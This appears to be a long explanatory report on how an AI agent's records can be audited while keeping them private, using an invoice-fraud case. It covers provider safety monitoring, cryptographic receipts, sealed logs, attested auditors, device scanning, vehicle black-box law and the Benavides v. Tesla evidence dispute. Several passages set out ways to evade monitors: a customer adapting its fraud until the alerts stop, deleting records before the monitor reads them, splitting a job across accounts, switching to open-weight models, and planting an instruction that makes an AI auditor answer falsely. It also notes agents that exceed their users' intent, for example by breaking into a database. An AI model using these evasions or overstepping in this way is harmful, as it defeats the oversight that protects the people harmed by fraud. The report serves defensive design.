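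Monitoring software must have the decrypted content at some point to look for patterns in it, even if no OpenAI employee has access to it. The customer therefore needs some assurance that the software sends out only the category and severity. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's team for such systems, proposes encryption and secure hardware that can prove what software it is running. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals and software updates. Updates matter because whoever can change the monitoring software can change what it reports.

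OpenAI promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September. The technical details were not public when The Next Web published *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Without them, customers have to trust OpenAI's description.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic changed course in September. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it acknowledged that many companies, especially in regulated industries, had found the 30-day rule difficult, and denied that the rule had been a way to get training data. The new scheme lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention.

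More than 100 customers gave input on the design, including eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Scott DePasquale, who runs the group, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the banks asked who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can access, and when a human may look. These questions are worth asking about all three schemes.

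| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The company storing it, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
| What software reads it | The storing company's safety systems | OpenAI's automated systems | Safety systems run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google on their platforms |
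| Who gets the alert | The company running the safety systems | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Which people may see content | Approved reviewers, after a flag | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |

The last column assumes that the customer has chosen every protection. Storing data with the customer, using the customer's own keys and fully automating review are separate options, so a company that chooses only the storage option may not have excluded human reviewers at Anthropic.

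The scheme entered public beta in late November. Each alert is a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team collects from its storage or through an interface. According to Pogorelec, a case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversation in its own records. The monitoring also covers agents that do more than their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database.

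Thirty-day retention is still the default for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. On Bedrock, eligible customers have temporary zero retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will retain all their traffic for up to 30 days. AWS says the plan is to let these customers use their own keys and storage for the retained traffic.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, "zero data retention" describes only what the provider keeps. The customer now stores its prompts and outputs for monitoring, which it might not have done before. This helps anyone who later wants an audit, because a record exists outside the laptop. If the accounting firm used the scheme, its cloud storage might still hold the instruction and the forged email after the bookkeeper had deleted the session, though the client would have to get them from the firm.

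### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank's password, or a bank's agent is accessing systems it shouldn't, the bank's security team has a strong reason to investigate and knows best what activity is normal.

Alerting the company that uses an agent works badly when the company itself is the wrongdoer. A firm set up to commit fraud would receive the alerts about its own fraud and could change its methods until they stopped. A respectable company might also withhold an alert that exposed it to a lawsuit.

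On paper, OpenAI's scheme deals with this better because OpenAI gets its own signal and can suspend the account. In its announcement, Anthropic says that flags go directly to the customer but doesn't say what, if anything, it learns from them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that its real-time filters and enforcement systems still apply to customers with temporary zero retention, and that it may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. Eligibility checks may also keep out the crudest frauds. None of these measures replaces the ability to review activity across sessions, which was the original reason for retaining data.

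Customers reply that an outside reviewer would often break the rules just by reading their records. Lawyers' files are privileged, and banks hold information that could move share prices. Their own staff already have the training and clearance to read such material. In Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo praises an arrangement in which it keeps custody of the data "while Anthropic operates the detection". This argument is reasonable for a bank with regulators and a large security department, but less convincing for a small company whose only administrator is also the person misusing the agent.

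Whoever controls the storage and the keys may also be able to cut off the monitor's access or delete records before it reads them. Neither company explains in its announcement how the monitor would detect this. Making the local log tamper-evident would help, provided that someone other than the customer kept the latest hash.

### How much the provider can still see

A category and a severity give a model provider little basis for judging a customer's activity. If OpenAI receives the signal "cyberattack, high" about a company that tests its clients' defences, it can't tell from the signal alone whether the activity is paid testing or a real attack. If OpenAI suspends the account, the company can appeal by sharing the conversations, which may contain its clients' secrets. The company can refuse, but it may then lose access to the model, so the choice is not entirely voluntary.

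The provider may also lose the ability to detect patterns that span several customers. Anthropic originally cited comparing activity across accounts as one reason for retention. If each customer's data is stored separately under its own key, a monitor may be able to compare accounts within one customer but not across customers. An attacker with stolen passwords from three companies could then split a job among their accounts, and the monitor might not connect the parts. The providers might have a way around this, but their announcements don't describe one.

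A provider that cannot compare payments across firms could miss frauds like the forged invoice. One payment of €8,400 to a new account is unremarkable. But if agents at 200 unrelated firms all paid the same new account within a week, a provider that could compare the payments might spot the fraud on the second day. No single firm could, but a bank might if enough of the firms used it.

Even when these systems have a full view, they are designed to detect serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and stolen credentials. They are not designed to determine whether a bookkeeper skipped a phone call. An alert might start an inquiry into the payment, but the firm would need the underlying record to finish the inquiry.

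### Consumers and local models

Neither of the newer schemes covers people on consumer plans, but their providers usually have the data anyway. Anthropic retains consumer conversations, and OpenAI's zero data retention never applied to personal ChatGPT plans. A freelance bookkeeper on such a plan therefore has less privacy from the provider than a bank does, but a better chance that a copy survives. If the bookkeeper's zero-retention arrangement had been subject to the 30-day rule, the client would have had about a month to ask for the provider's copy to be preserved.

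Models that run entirely on the user's device are outside all three schemes, because no request reaches a provider. An employer can still collect events from the agent software on a laptop it manages, but nobody has that power over a freelancer's own machine.

Even in the cloud, retention rules can be looser for open-weight models. On Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days but exempts gpt-oss. Strict retention would achieve little for a model that attackers can run on their own hardware. Someone planning a campaign across many sessions can avoid the monitoring by choosing such a model, if it is good enough for the job.

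## Checking a record from outside without collecting it

The freelance bookkeeper's client wants to know what the bookkeeper typed, which account number the agent used and whether anybody phoned the supplier, and doesn't need a copy of the whole laptop to find out. The companies the agent contacted can supply some of this information. The rest has to come from the local record, preferably without exposing the other people whose affairs are in it.

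### A receipt from the bank

A receipt is a signed statement by the recipient of an agent's action, saying what it received. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a receipt system called Sello, in which every service an agent contacts acts as a witness. The paper compares Sello with Apple's Find My network. An AirTag has no internet connection, so passing iPhones report its location, encrypted so that only its owner can read it.

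For the invoice, Sello would work like this:

1. The agent's owner creates two linked keys, a public one that encrypts receipts and a private one that decrypts them.
2. The issuer of the agent's access token, the digital pass it shows to the bank, puts the public key in the token and signs it. The agent can't substitute another key without breaking the signature.
3. The agent sends the bank the token and the request to pay €8,400.
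4. The bank checks the token, then makes the payment or refuses it.
5. The bank writes a receipt containing the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key and signs it with its own key.
6. The bank sends the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns proof that it has added it.
7. Later, the owner asks the log for every receipt filed under the token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

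The agent and the bookkeeper can't forge such a receipt because they don't have the bank's signing key. If the bookkeeper changed the account number in the local log, the hash of the altered request would not match the receipt. But the receipt needn't contain the account number or the amount, so the client would still need a copy of the request to compare with the receipt.

Receipts are small and quick to produce. Each takes up 467 bytes, and creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds on Figuera's laptop, not counting the time to send it to a public log. An owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds.

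Sello protects an owner from a faulty agent or a dishonest company running it, but in the invoice dispute the owner is a suspect. If the bookkeeper holds the only private key, the client can't read the receipt without the bookkeeper's help. Because the money came from the client's account, the bank could put the client's public key in the token instead. Figuera also sketches a version, not yet built, that encrypts each receipt for both the owner and a regulator, and the client could take the regulator's place.

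The bank never saw what the bookkeeper typed, but a receipt from the mail service could help authenticate the forged email. If the hash of the search results in the local log matches the hash in the receipt, the agent received exactly that text.

Figuera acknowledges these gaps. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a service could conspire with whoever runs the agent. A log could also return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and all ten would pass every check. Owners can guard against this by searching several logs or downloading a whole one, which takes more work.

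The biggest obstacle is that services have no reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. He suggests that payment systems could require receipts before they settle a transaction. For a single bank transfer, the client already has a statement with most of the same information. Receipts would be more useful for a job where an agent contacts 30 small services that keep poor records.

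No outside party can issue a receipt for something that happens only on the laptop. Only the local record could show whether the agent opened last year's invoice and ignored the correct account number on it, or whether it read another client's payroll.

### Knowing that an agent sent the request

The bank's records are less useful if the bank can't tell the agent's actions from the bookkeeper's. Many agents use someone else's credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

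*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, which are labels attached to an agent's requests. An identifier can link to an "agent card" that describes the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people responsible for it. The paper also proposes that services keep activity logs. A bank's log would cover only what the agent sent to the bank, but the bookkeeper couldn't edit it.

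A company that runs agents for its customers can attach these labels automatically, but no such company is involved when people run agents on their own hardware. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could address this by refusing requests from unlabelled agents. An agent could get around the rule by operating the bank's website as a person would. The rule could also push people towards a few certified companies, which might themselves log too much.

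They offer several ways to limit that pressure, including free certification and applying the requirement only to risky services. Courts or regulators could also consider whether someone used an identifier when deciding who is liable. That seems the best fit for freelancers, because identifiers would be optional but using one would give them a stronger position in a dispute.

Some of the tools for outside checks already exist. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a draft standard under which an agent signs its web requests and its provider publishes the key for checking those signatures at a web address. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs its agent traffic, and several large network companies, including Cloudflare and Akamai, verify such signatures.

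A valid signature shows that someone holding the published key signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the user authorised the request. It also doesn't cover the body of the request unless the agent adds a hash of the body, which the draft doesn't require. A payment request would normally carry the amount and account number in the body, so a bank that kept only the basic signature could prove that the agent had contacted it, but not that the agent had asked it to send €8,400 to the fraudster.

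Identifiers can also expose the people behind agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a pseudonymous identifier that works like a licence plate. The bank would see only the identifier, and a separate registry would link it to a person. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive details and release them only through legal process. This would help when nobody knows whose agent caused the harm, but the client already knows who the bookkeeper is.

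Payment companies are working on ways to record what the user allowed, which is closer to the client's question. In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised an agent to buy. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), the user's device signs limits such as a maximum amount and a list of approved payees. The agent signs the final purchase, and the payment network checks it against the limits. The shopping details go to the merchant and the payment details go to the network.

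The system is for purchases, so supplier invoices might need their own version. If the bookkeeper had signed a list of approved accounts, the payment to a new account would have failed before any money moved. If the bookkeeper had approved the new account, the client could prove it. However, the record mainly contains structured limits, so a remark like "don't bother checking" might not appear in it. The specification is still an early draft and excludes dispute resolution.

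### Opening one entry of a sealed log

The exact wording of the bookkeeper's instruction is probably only on the laptop. If the software computed a hash tree from the log and someone stored its root hash outside the laptop at the time, the bookkeeper can disclose only that instruction and prove that it belongs to the original log.

The record's content has to be protected in a way that still lets an outside auditor check it. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) explains why three obvious methods fall short. If the software redacts an entry before sealing it, an auditor can't tell what was removed. If it stores only hashes, nobody can check the content against a rule. If it encrypts everything, the person under audit usually holds the key.

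Agent Flight Recorder, the prototype that combines a hash chain, a tree and anchors, encrypts each entry with its own key. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the encrypted contents separate from the sealed log, which holds only hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool's name. The software derives a key for each batch of entries from a master secret, then derives each entry's key from the batch key. Nobody can work out the batch key from an entry's key.

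To reveal the instruction without revealing the other entries, the bookkeeper gives the client the encrypted entry, its key and the hashes that connect it to the anchor. The client decrypts the entry, hashes the text, and combines the result with the supplied hashes to check that they produce the anchored value.

This protection depends on cooperation. A court could compel the bookkeeper to hand over the batch key, which opens everything in that batch, or only the keys to particular entries. Either order exposes the contents only if someone has kept them in encrypted form.

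Even one entry may reveal too much. The agent's mailbox search might have returned the forged email along with six messages about other clients. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a technical standard by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), lets the holder of a record disclose single fields. The software replaces each field with a hash computed from its value and a random number called a salt. To disclose a field, the holder reveals its value and salt, and the reader recalculates the hash to check that it matches.

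Without the salt, the client could guess hidden values. A salary below €100,000, counted in cents, has ten million possible values, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within seconds. With a long random salt, the client would have to guess the salt as well, which isn't feasible.

Agent developers have started to propose similar techniques. *Mandato* (2026) replaces sensitive values in an agent's log with hashes so that someone can disclose the values later. *aiAuthZ* (2026), much like Sharif's draft, erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the hashes.

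The person disclosing the entries can mislead by choosing which ones to open. The bookkeeper might open "please pay the supplier's invoice" and leave closed a message sent a minute later that said "don't bother checking", and every proof would still be valid. The client should therefore ask for every message the user typed between the start of the session and the payment. If the sealed log shows each entry's number and type, the client can count the user's messages and see whether any are missing.

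### Letting a program read the log

Sometimes the client needs only a yes-or-no answer. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes an AI auditor that reads private files and answers simple questions about them. The auditor runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading or changing what is inside.

In the invoice dispute, the bookkeeper would start the auditor on a cloud service with this kind of hardware. Both sides could inspect the auditor's code beforehand, and the hardware would sign a report confirming that it was running that code. The bookkeeper would then send a hash of each file in the log, and the auditor would stop if a file didn't match its hash.

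The client might ask, "Did the user tell the agent to skip any checks?" The auditor would search the log and reply "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", with a signed certificate but no explanation. It would encrypt its detailed findings so that only the bookkeeper could open them, for instance to show them to a court.

Rowstron limits how much the client can learn by capping the number of questions. An answer with four possible values carries at most 2 bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key, but enough to reveal short secrets. The client could find the salary in the earlier example with 24 questions of the form "Is it above €50,000?", because 24 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than ten million values. The auditor would also need to refuse questions unrelated to the payment.

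The hashes prove only that the files didn't change during the audit, so the client still needs an anchor from the day of the payment. The bookkeeper could also hide an instruction in the log for the auditor to answer "false". Rowstron accepts that the system can't reliably prevent this and relies on a signed transcript, which would let someone find the instruction later.

Using a more competent model can also mean less privacy. A small model can run entirely inside the secure hardware, but a stronger one may have to run on the servers of an outside provider, who would then see parts of the log. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, checking, for example, whether the code implemented what the paper described. Judging whether an instruction was careless may be harder, since people could disagree about it even after reading the full text.

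### What a device can prove about itself

Rowstron's auditor depends on remote attestation, a report signed by a device's hardware that lists the software the device is running. The hardware hashes the software as it loads. The checker sends a random number so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The hardware signs the number and the hashes with a key the manufacturer vouches for, and the checker compares the hashes with those of software they trust.

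Phones support this fairly well. Apple's App Attest service lets a company check that a request came from a genuine copy of its app on a genuine Apple device. Android phones can attest whether the operating system is an approved version, and Google's Play Integrity service gives app makers a verdict on the app and the device. A bank could use these to check that an unmodified agent app had sent a payment request.

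Laptops are less suited to it. Windows 11 requires a security chip that can sign a report of the software that loaded at startup, but the report doesn't normally cover apps the user opens later. Intel has dropped SGX, its technology for protected compartments, from newer consumer processors. An auditor like Rowstron's would therefore probably run in a data centre, and the bookkeeper would have to send it parts of the log.

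Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows how far attestation can go when one company controls the whole system. Apple introduced it in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its devices. Apple publishes the software images that run on the servers and lists their hashes in a transparency log. A user's device sends data only to a server that can prove it is running a listed image. Outside researchers can examine the images and run them in a test environment on a Mac.

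It is harder for the client to check a user's laptop than for users to check a company's servers, because the laptop's user can choose the software and open the case. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that extracted secret attestation keys from server systems with Intel and AMD processors. It required physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000. Few freelancers would attempt this over €8,400, but a company hiding a large fraud might.

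Even a genuine attestation doesn't show that a record is true. Otsuka and colleagues note that an attested credential identifies the running process but doesn't guarantee what it will do next. An approved version of the agent software can still have a bug that makes it record false approvals.

### Proving a fact without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data, using mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The prover starts with the private log, its public anchor and a precisely worded statement. Software turns the statement into equations that data can satisfy only if the statement is true of it. It then produces a proof that the prover knows data that satisfies the equations and matches the anchor. The client checks the proof and learns only that the statement is true.

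The bookkeeper might prove, for example, that the log contains an approval entry dated before the payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly suggest, as future work, proving that an event occurred and complied with a policy, without opening the log entry.

The statement to be proved has to be exact enough to write as an equation. "The approval came before the payment" can be written that way, but "the instruction was careless" can't, which Rowstron gives as a reason for using an AI auditor instead. In principle, the bookkeeper could combine the two by running an agreed AI model on the log and proving that this model, given this log, answered "no".

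Proving that a language model's calculation was done correctly takes a lot of computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported that a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes on a graphics processor and was less than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (2025) reported a proof time of under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. Newer systems are probably faster.

Fifteen minutes would be acceptable for a one-word verdict in a dispute over €8,400. But a model normally writes one token at a time, with a new calculation for each, so proving thousands of tokens of reasoning could take much longer. The models in these experiments were also much weaker than the ones people would want judging a case.

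### Software that scans the record and reports

All these methods require someone to ask a question. A scanner on the laptop could instead read the agent's record continuously and alert an outsider when it found something suspicious. Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards look for serious misuse in records stored off the laptop. A scanner on the laptop could also cover local models, and the record would never have to leave.

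In August 2021, Apple tried to introduce a scanner that would run on iPhones and compare photos bound for iCloud with a list of known child abuse images. The phone would attach an encrypted result to each photo, and Apple could read the results only after an account had about 30 matches. Apple staff would then review the matches before reporting the account.

Within weeks, outsiders had extracted the matching software from Apple's operating system and created different images that it treated as the same. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later said that scanning people's private data would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to demands for broader surveillance.

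In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), fourteen security researchers argued against systems that scan users' devices. They objected that scanning searches everyone's devices without suspicion, whereas police would normally need a reason to search one. They also doubted that scanning could stay within its original limits, because a government can demand that an installed scanner look for something else, and users can't easily check a secret list of targets. Criminals can also study the scanner on their own devices and learn to evade it or trigger false reports about other people.

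Supporters answered some of these objections. Apple said it would refuse government demands to extend the list, and planned to use only entries supplied by child safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. Levy and Robinson, two senior British intelligence officials, wrote in 2022 that they saw no reason why scanning on devices couldn't be done safely in many situations. They also stressed the harm to children when services can't detect abuse at all. Apple's safeguards would make misuse harder, but its promise to refuse governments only helps if the company can keep it.

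The same argument has shaped European law-making. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to detect child abuse material, even in encrypted messages. The European Parliament adopted a position in November 2023 that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025, the member states' governments agreed on a position that would let companies continue scanning voluntarily but would not require them to scan.

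Scanning an agent's record would be more intrusive than Apple's plan, which was to check photos that users were already uploading for copies of known images. There is no list of known careless instructions to match, so a scanner for agent misconduct would have to interpret everything the user typed and everything the agent read, including questions about health or money.

Scanning the records would also produce many false alarms. Suppose agents run a million sessions a day and 100 involve fraud. A scanner that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions would report 90 real cases and about 1,000 innocent ones. Somebody would then have to read the private records of about eleven innocent users for each fraud caught.

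Most of these objections weaken if the scanner reports only to the user. Apple did release a feature that detects nude images in children's messages on the device and warns the child without notifying Apple. An agent could similarly warn the bookkeeper that the supplier's account number had changed. This might have prevented the loss without revealing to anyone else what was on the laptop, but it wouldn't stop a user who wanted the fraud to succeed.

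### Who controls a laptop that must prove itself

A scanner or recorder that the user can switch off is of limited use against a dishonest user. Attestation could reveal that it was off, and a bank could then refuse the agent's payments. The bookkeeper could still change the software, but would lose access to the bank by doing so.

Some banking apps already won't run on alternative versions of Android, even ones that security specialists respect, because the phone fails Google's checks. In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a similar system for web browsers. Critics objected that websites could use it to block unapproved browsers and modifications, and Google dropped the proposal that year.

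What owners gave up would depend on what the bank required. If it accepted only agents from three companies, running on unmodified operating systems, the bookkeeper couldn't repair a fault in the logging, block a scanner or switch to an open-source agent. Chan and colleagues' concern about certified companies would then fully apply.

A bank could require attestation only for a small recorder, running in its own protected compartment, that every agent payment had to pass through. The bookkeeper could change anything else on the laptop. If the bank also accepted any recorder with public source code that independent testers had checked, no single company could decide which agents people were allowed to use. Such a compartment isn't easy to build on today's laptops, and a bank might find it cheaper to approve a few large suppliers. Customers who refused attestation could still confirm each payment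 by hand, which would probably be safer anyway when paying a new supplier account.

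## Who may read vehicle and aircraft recorders

Cars and airliners have carried protected recorders for decades, so lawmakers have already had to decide who may read them when something goes wrong. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots and other autonomous systems with a similar recorder. It would continuously record what a robot sensed and did, along with relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out why it had hurt someone. The comparison between AI logs and flight recorders largely goes back to that paper.

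"Black box" covers several devices, and the rules on access differ a good deal.

| Recorder | What it keeps | When it saves | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder in a US car | Seconds of speed, braking and throttle | In a crash | The owner or lessee, and others under five exceptions |
| Event data recorder in an EU car | Similar data, with nothing that identifies the car | In a crash | Authorities, for accident research and analysis |
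| Recorder for automated driving | Times at which control passed between driver and system | At each such moment | Whoever national law allows |
| Flight data recorder | 25 hours of measurements | Throughout the flight | Accident investigators, who can publish the data |
| Cockpit voice recorder | The last hours of cockpit sound | Throughout the flight | Accident investigators, who can publish only a transcript |

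### The seconds before a crash

A car's event data recorder is usually part of the module that fires the airbags. It takes readings constantly and overwrites them in temporary memory. Under the American rules, Part 563, it must save them if an airbag fires or if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.

Carmakers were already fitting recorders voluntarily when *Event Data Recorders* (2006), a rule from the US road safety agency NHTSA, standardised what the devices record and required the data to survive a crash. Carmakers must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is on sale, so a crash investigator doesn't have to ask the manufacturer what the recorder contains.

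The original rule called for five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second, which increased the total for each measurement from 10 readings to about 200. The agency's research had found that five seconds covered less than 1% of the time drivers spent in intersection events, while 20 seconds could capture up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection, such as rolling through a stop sign.

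The longer recording was due in September 2027, but carmakers objected to the date. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) now requires it in 25% of each manufacturer's vehicles that have recorders from September 2028, rising each year to 100% from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

American law still doesn't require vehicles to have a recorder. Part 563 applies only to vehicles that have one, which a safety group estimated in comments to NHTSA at over 99%. The carmakers' association warned that some manufacturers might disable their recorders if they couldn't meet the 2027 date, and the agency cited that risk as a reason for the delay. The upgrade costs between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle. Agent software companies could make the same threat if faced with a strict standard for logs they keep voluntarily.

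### Five exceptions to the owner's control

The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 settled who owns the data. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Report 114-147*, no federal standard had previously covered its ownership, use or privacy. The Act makes it the property of the vehicle's owner or, for a leased vehicle, the lessee. Anyone else may retrieve it only in these cases:

- A court or an administrative authority authorises it. The usual standards for admitting evidence still apply.
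- An owner or lessee consents in writing, electronically or in an audio recording. Agreeing to a subscription that describes how a company will retrieve and use the data also counts.
- Federal investigators need it for an authorised safety investigation or inspection. They must not disclose the owner's personal information.
- Medical staff need it to decide on or provide emergency care after a crash.
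- Researchers use it to study traffic safety, without disclosing the owner's personal information or the vehicle identification number.

*Senate Committee Approves Modest Driver Privacy Bill* (2015), by the privacy group EPIC, noted that the same committee had approved a stronger bill the year before. EPIC had been pressing for safeguards on recorder data.

The wording of the consent rule weakens its protection. The Act requires the consent of "an owner", and Hirst Applegate, a Wyoming law firm, points out that this need not be the person who owned the car when it crashed. An insurer that takes over a wreck after paying a claim could presumably consent to others reading evidence about the previous owner. A similar rule for laptops would let whoever bought the bookkeeper's old machine open every session still on it.

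The list has no exception for an injured person, so somebody hit by a car needs the owner's consent or a court's help to read the recorder. The bookkeeper's client is in roughly the same position.

State law can add exceptions that apply only for specific purposes. The New Jersey Legislature's *P.L.2015, Chapter 60* (2015) lets repairers and manufacturers retrieve the data only to diagnose, service or repair the vehicle. If a similar rule applied to agents, the software maker could read the log to fix a fault in its approval screen but couldn't use that access to prepare its defence against the client.

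The federal Act covers only the event data recorder. It does not cover video, navigation history or anything a car sends to its manufacturer, and modern cars produce a lot of all three.

### When police need a warrant

American courts disagree about whether police can read a crash recorder without a warrant. The best-known ruling against the police is *Mobley v. State*, which the Supreme Court of Georgia decided in 2019.

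Victor Mobley's Dodge Charger hit a Corvette that was pulling out of a driveway, killing both people in the Corvette. Before the wrecks were removed from the scene, officers connected a reader to the Charger's data port. The data indicated that the Charger was going almost 100 mph shortly before the collision. The next day, an officer got a warrant for the recorder itself.

The court held that the download was a search because the officers had physically entered the car to get information. It therefore didn't need to decide whether drivers can reasonably expect their speed data to stay private. Prosecutors argued that police would have obtained the data lawfully anyway, but they hadn't shown that anyone was seeking a warrant when police downloaded it. The court reversed the lower courts and ruled that the trial judge should have excluded the data.

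State appeals courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to read a car's recorder. In *People v. Diaz* (2013), a California court held that they didn't, reasoning that a driver can't expect privacy in a car's speed on a public road because anyone with a radar device can measure it. In *State v. Worsham* (2017), a Florida court held that police had needed a warrant to download data from an impounded car 12 days after a crash. It found that drivers have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the recorder and that nothing about the case was urgent.

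Even if the California court was right about cars, its argument would not apply to an agent's log, because a passerby cannot see what a bookkeeper types. The US Supreme Court also requires warrants for most phone searches.

### Anonymous recorders in Europe

The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 made event data recorders compulsory in new types of car from July 2022 and in all new cars from July 2024. Drivers can't switch them off.

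The regulation protects privacy mainly by limiting what the device can store. A recorder must not be able to store the last four digits of the vehicle-specific part of the identification number, or anything else that would identify the individual car or its owner. It records the vehicle's type and version so researchers can compare how different models perform. National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis, under EU or national law.

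This makes it much harder to misuse a large collection of recordings. It protects an individual driver less after a crash, because whoever plugs in the reader can see whose car it is. National law largely determines what courts can do with the data.

An agent's log would be much harder to anonymize. Even without the bookkeeper's name, it would still contain the invoice, the client's bank details and several other people's emails, any of which could identify the bookkeeper.

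### Who was driving

Once a car can drive itself, an investigator has to know whether the person or the system was in control. Event data recorders weren't designed to show this. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without the driver's constant attention, therefore requires an additional device called a data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD.

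The recorder stores a timestamp and a label for each relevant event, such as when someone switches the driving system on or off, or when the system asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The entries must survive a serious crash and resist manipulation. Under the UN regulation, national and regional law determines who may access them.

Germany's Road Traffic Act has an access rule that would help the bookkeeper's client. Cars with highly or fully automated driving must store the time and position of each change of control. If such a car is in an accident, its keeper must arrange for other people to get this data when they need it to pursue or defend a legal claim. The law normally requires deletion after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The injured party therefore has a right to only a small, relevant part of the record.

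The United States has no equivalent requirement. In 2026, NHTSA declined to adopt an engineering standard for such recorders, saying the standard was outside the scope of that rule. The agency is helping to draft a global rule on automated driving that may include the recorders, and a US vote in favour would require NHTSA to begin a separate rulemaking.

A payment agent could keep an equally sparse record. It might show that the bookkeeper gave an instruction at 14:01, the agent asked for approval at 14:03, and the payment went out at 14:04 without approval. That would answer one of the client's questions without exposing any emails, though it wouldn't show what the instruction said.

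### Benavides v. Tesla

A long public dispute over a vehicle's local record began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on the evening of 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on when he looked away from the road to find a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, hit a parked vehicle and struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

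Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that moments after the impact, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" that included what its cameras had detected. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

The police held the wrecked Tesla, and in June 2019 Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of its computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting arranged by one of Tesla's lawyers. Riso later testified that the technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew the technician's testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

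Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) is hostile to the company, but it draws on the trial transcripts. Riso asked whether he needed a subpoena for the crash data. He testified that Tesla's lawyer said no and told him what to write in a letter instead. Tesla then sent call logs and the owner's manual, but not the snapshot.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) explains how the search for the data failed. The plaintiffs began asking for it in May 2023. Tesla searched its indexes for the snapshot under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, and found neither. It concluded that the car had never sent the file and told the plaintiffs so. In May 2024, it told the court that it had no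 more data to produce.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, strongly opposed this because the computer might update itself and destroy the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to examine the data.

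That October, he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents. Within minutes he found the crash data, which the car had marked for deletion but not erased, and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. Electrek reports that the traces on the car included the file's hash and its location on Tesla's servers. The hash could confirm that a copy from the company matched the original, so the car had accidentally kept something close to an anchor.

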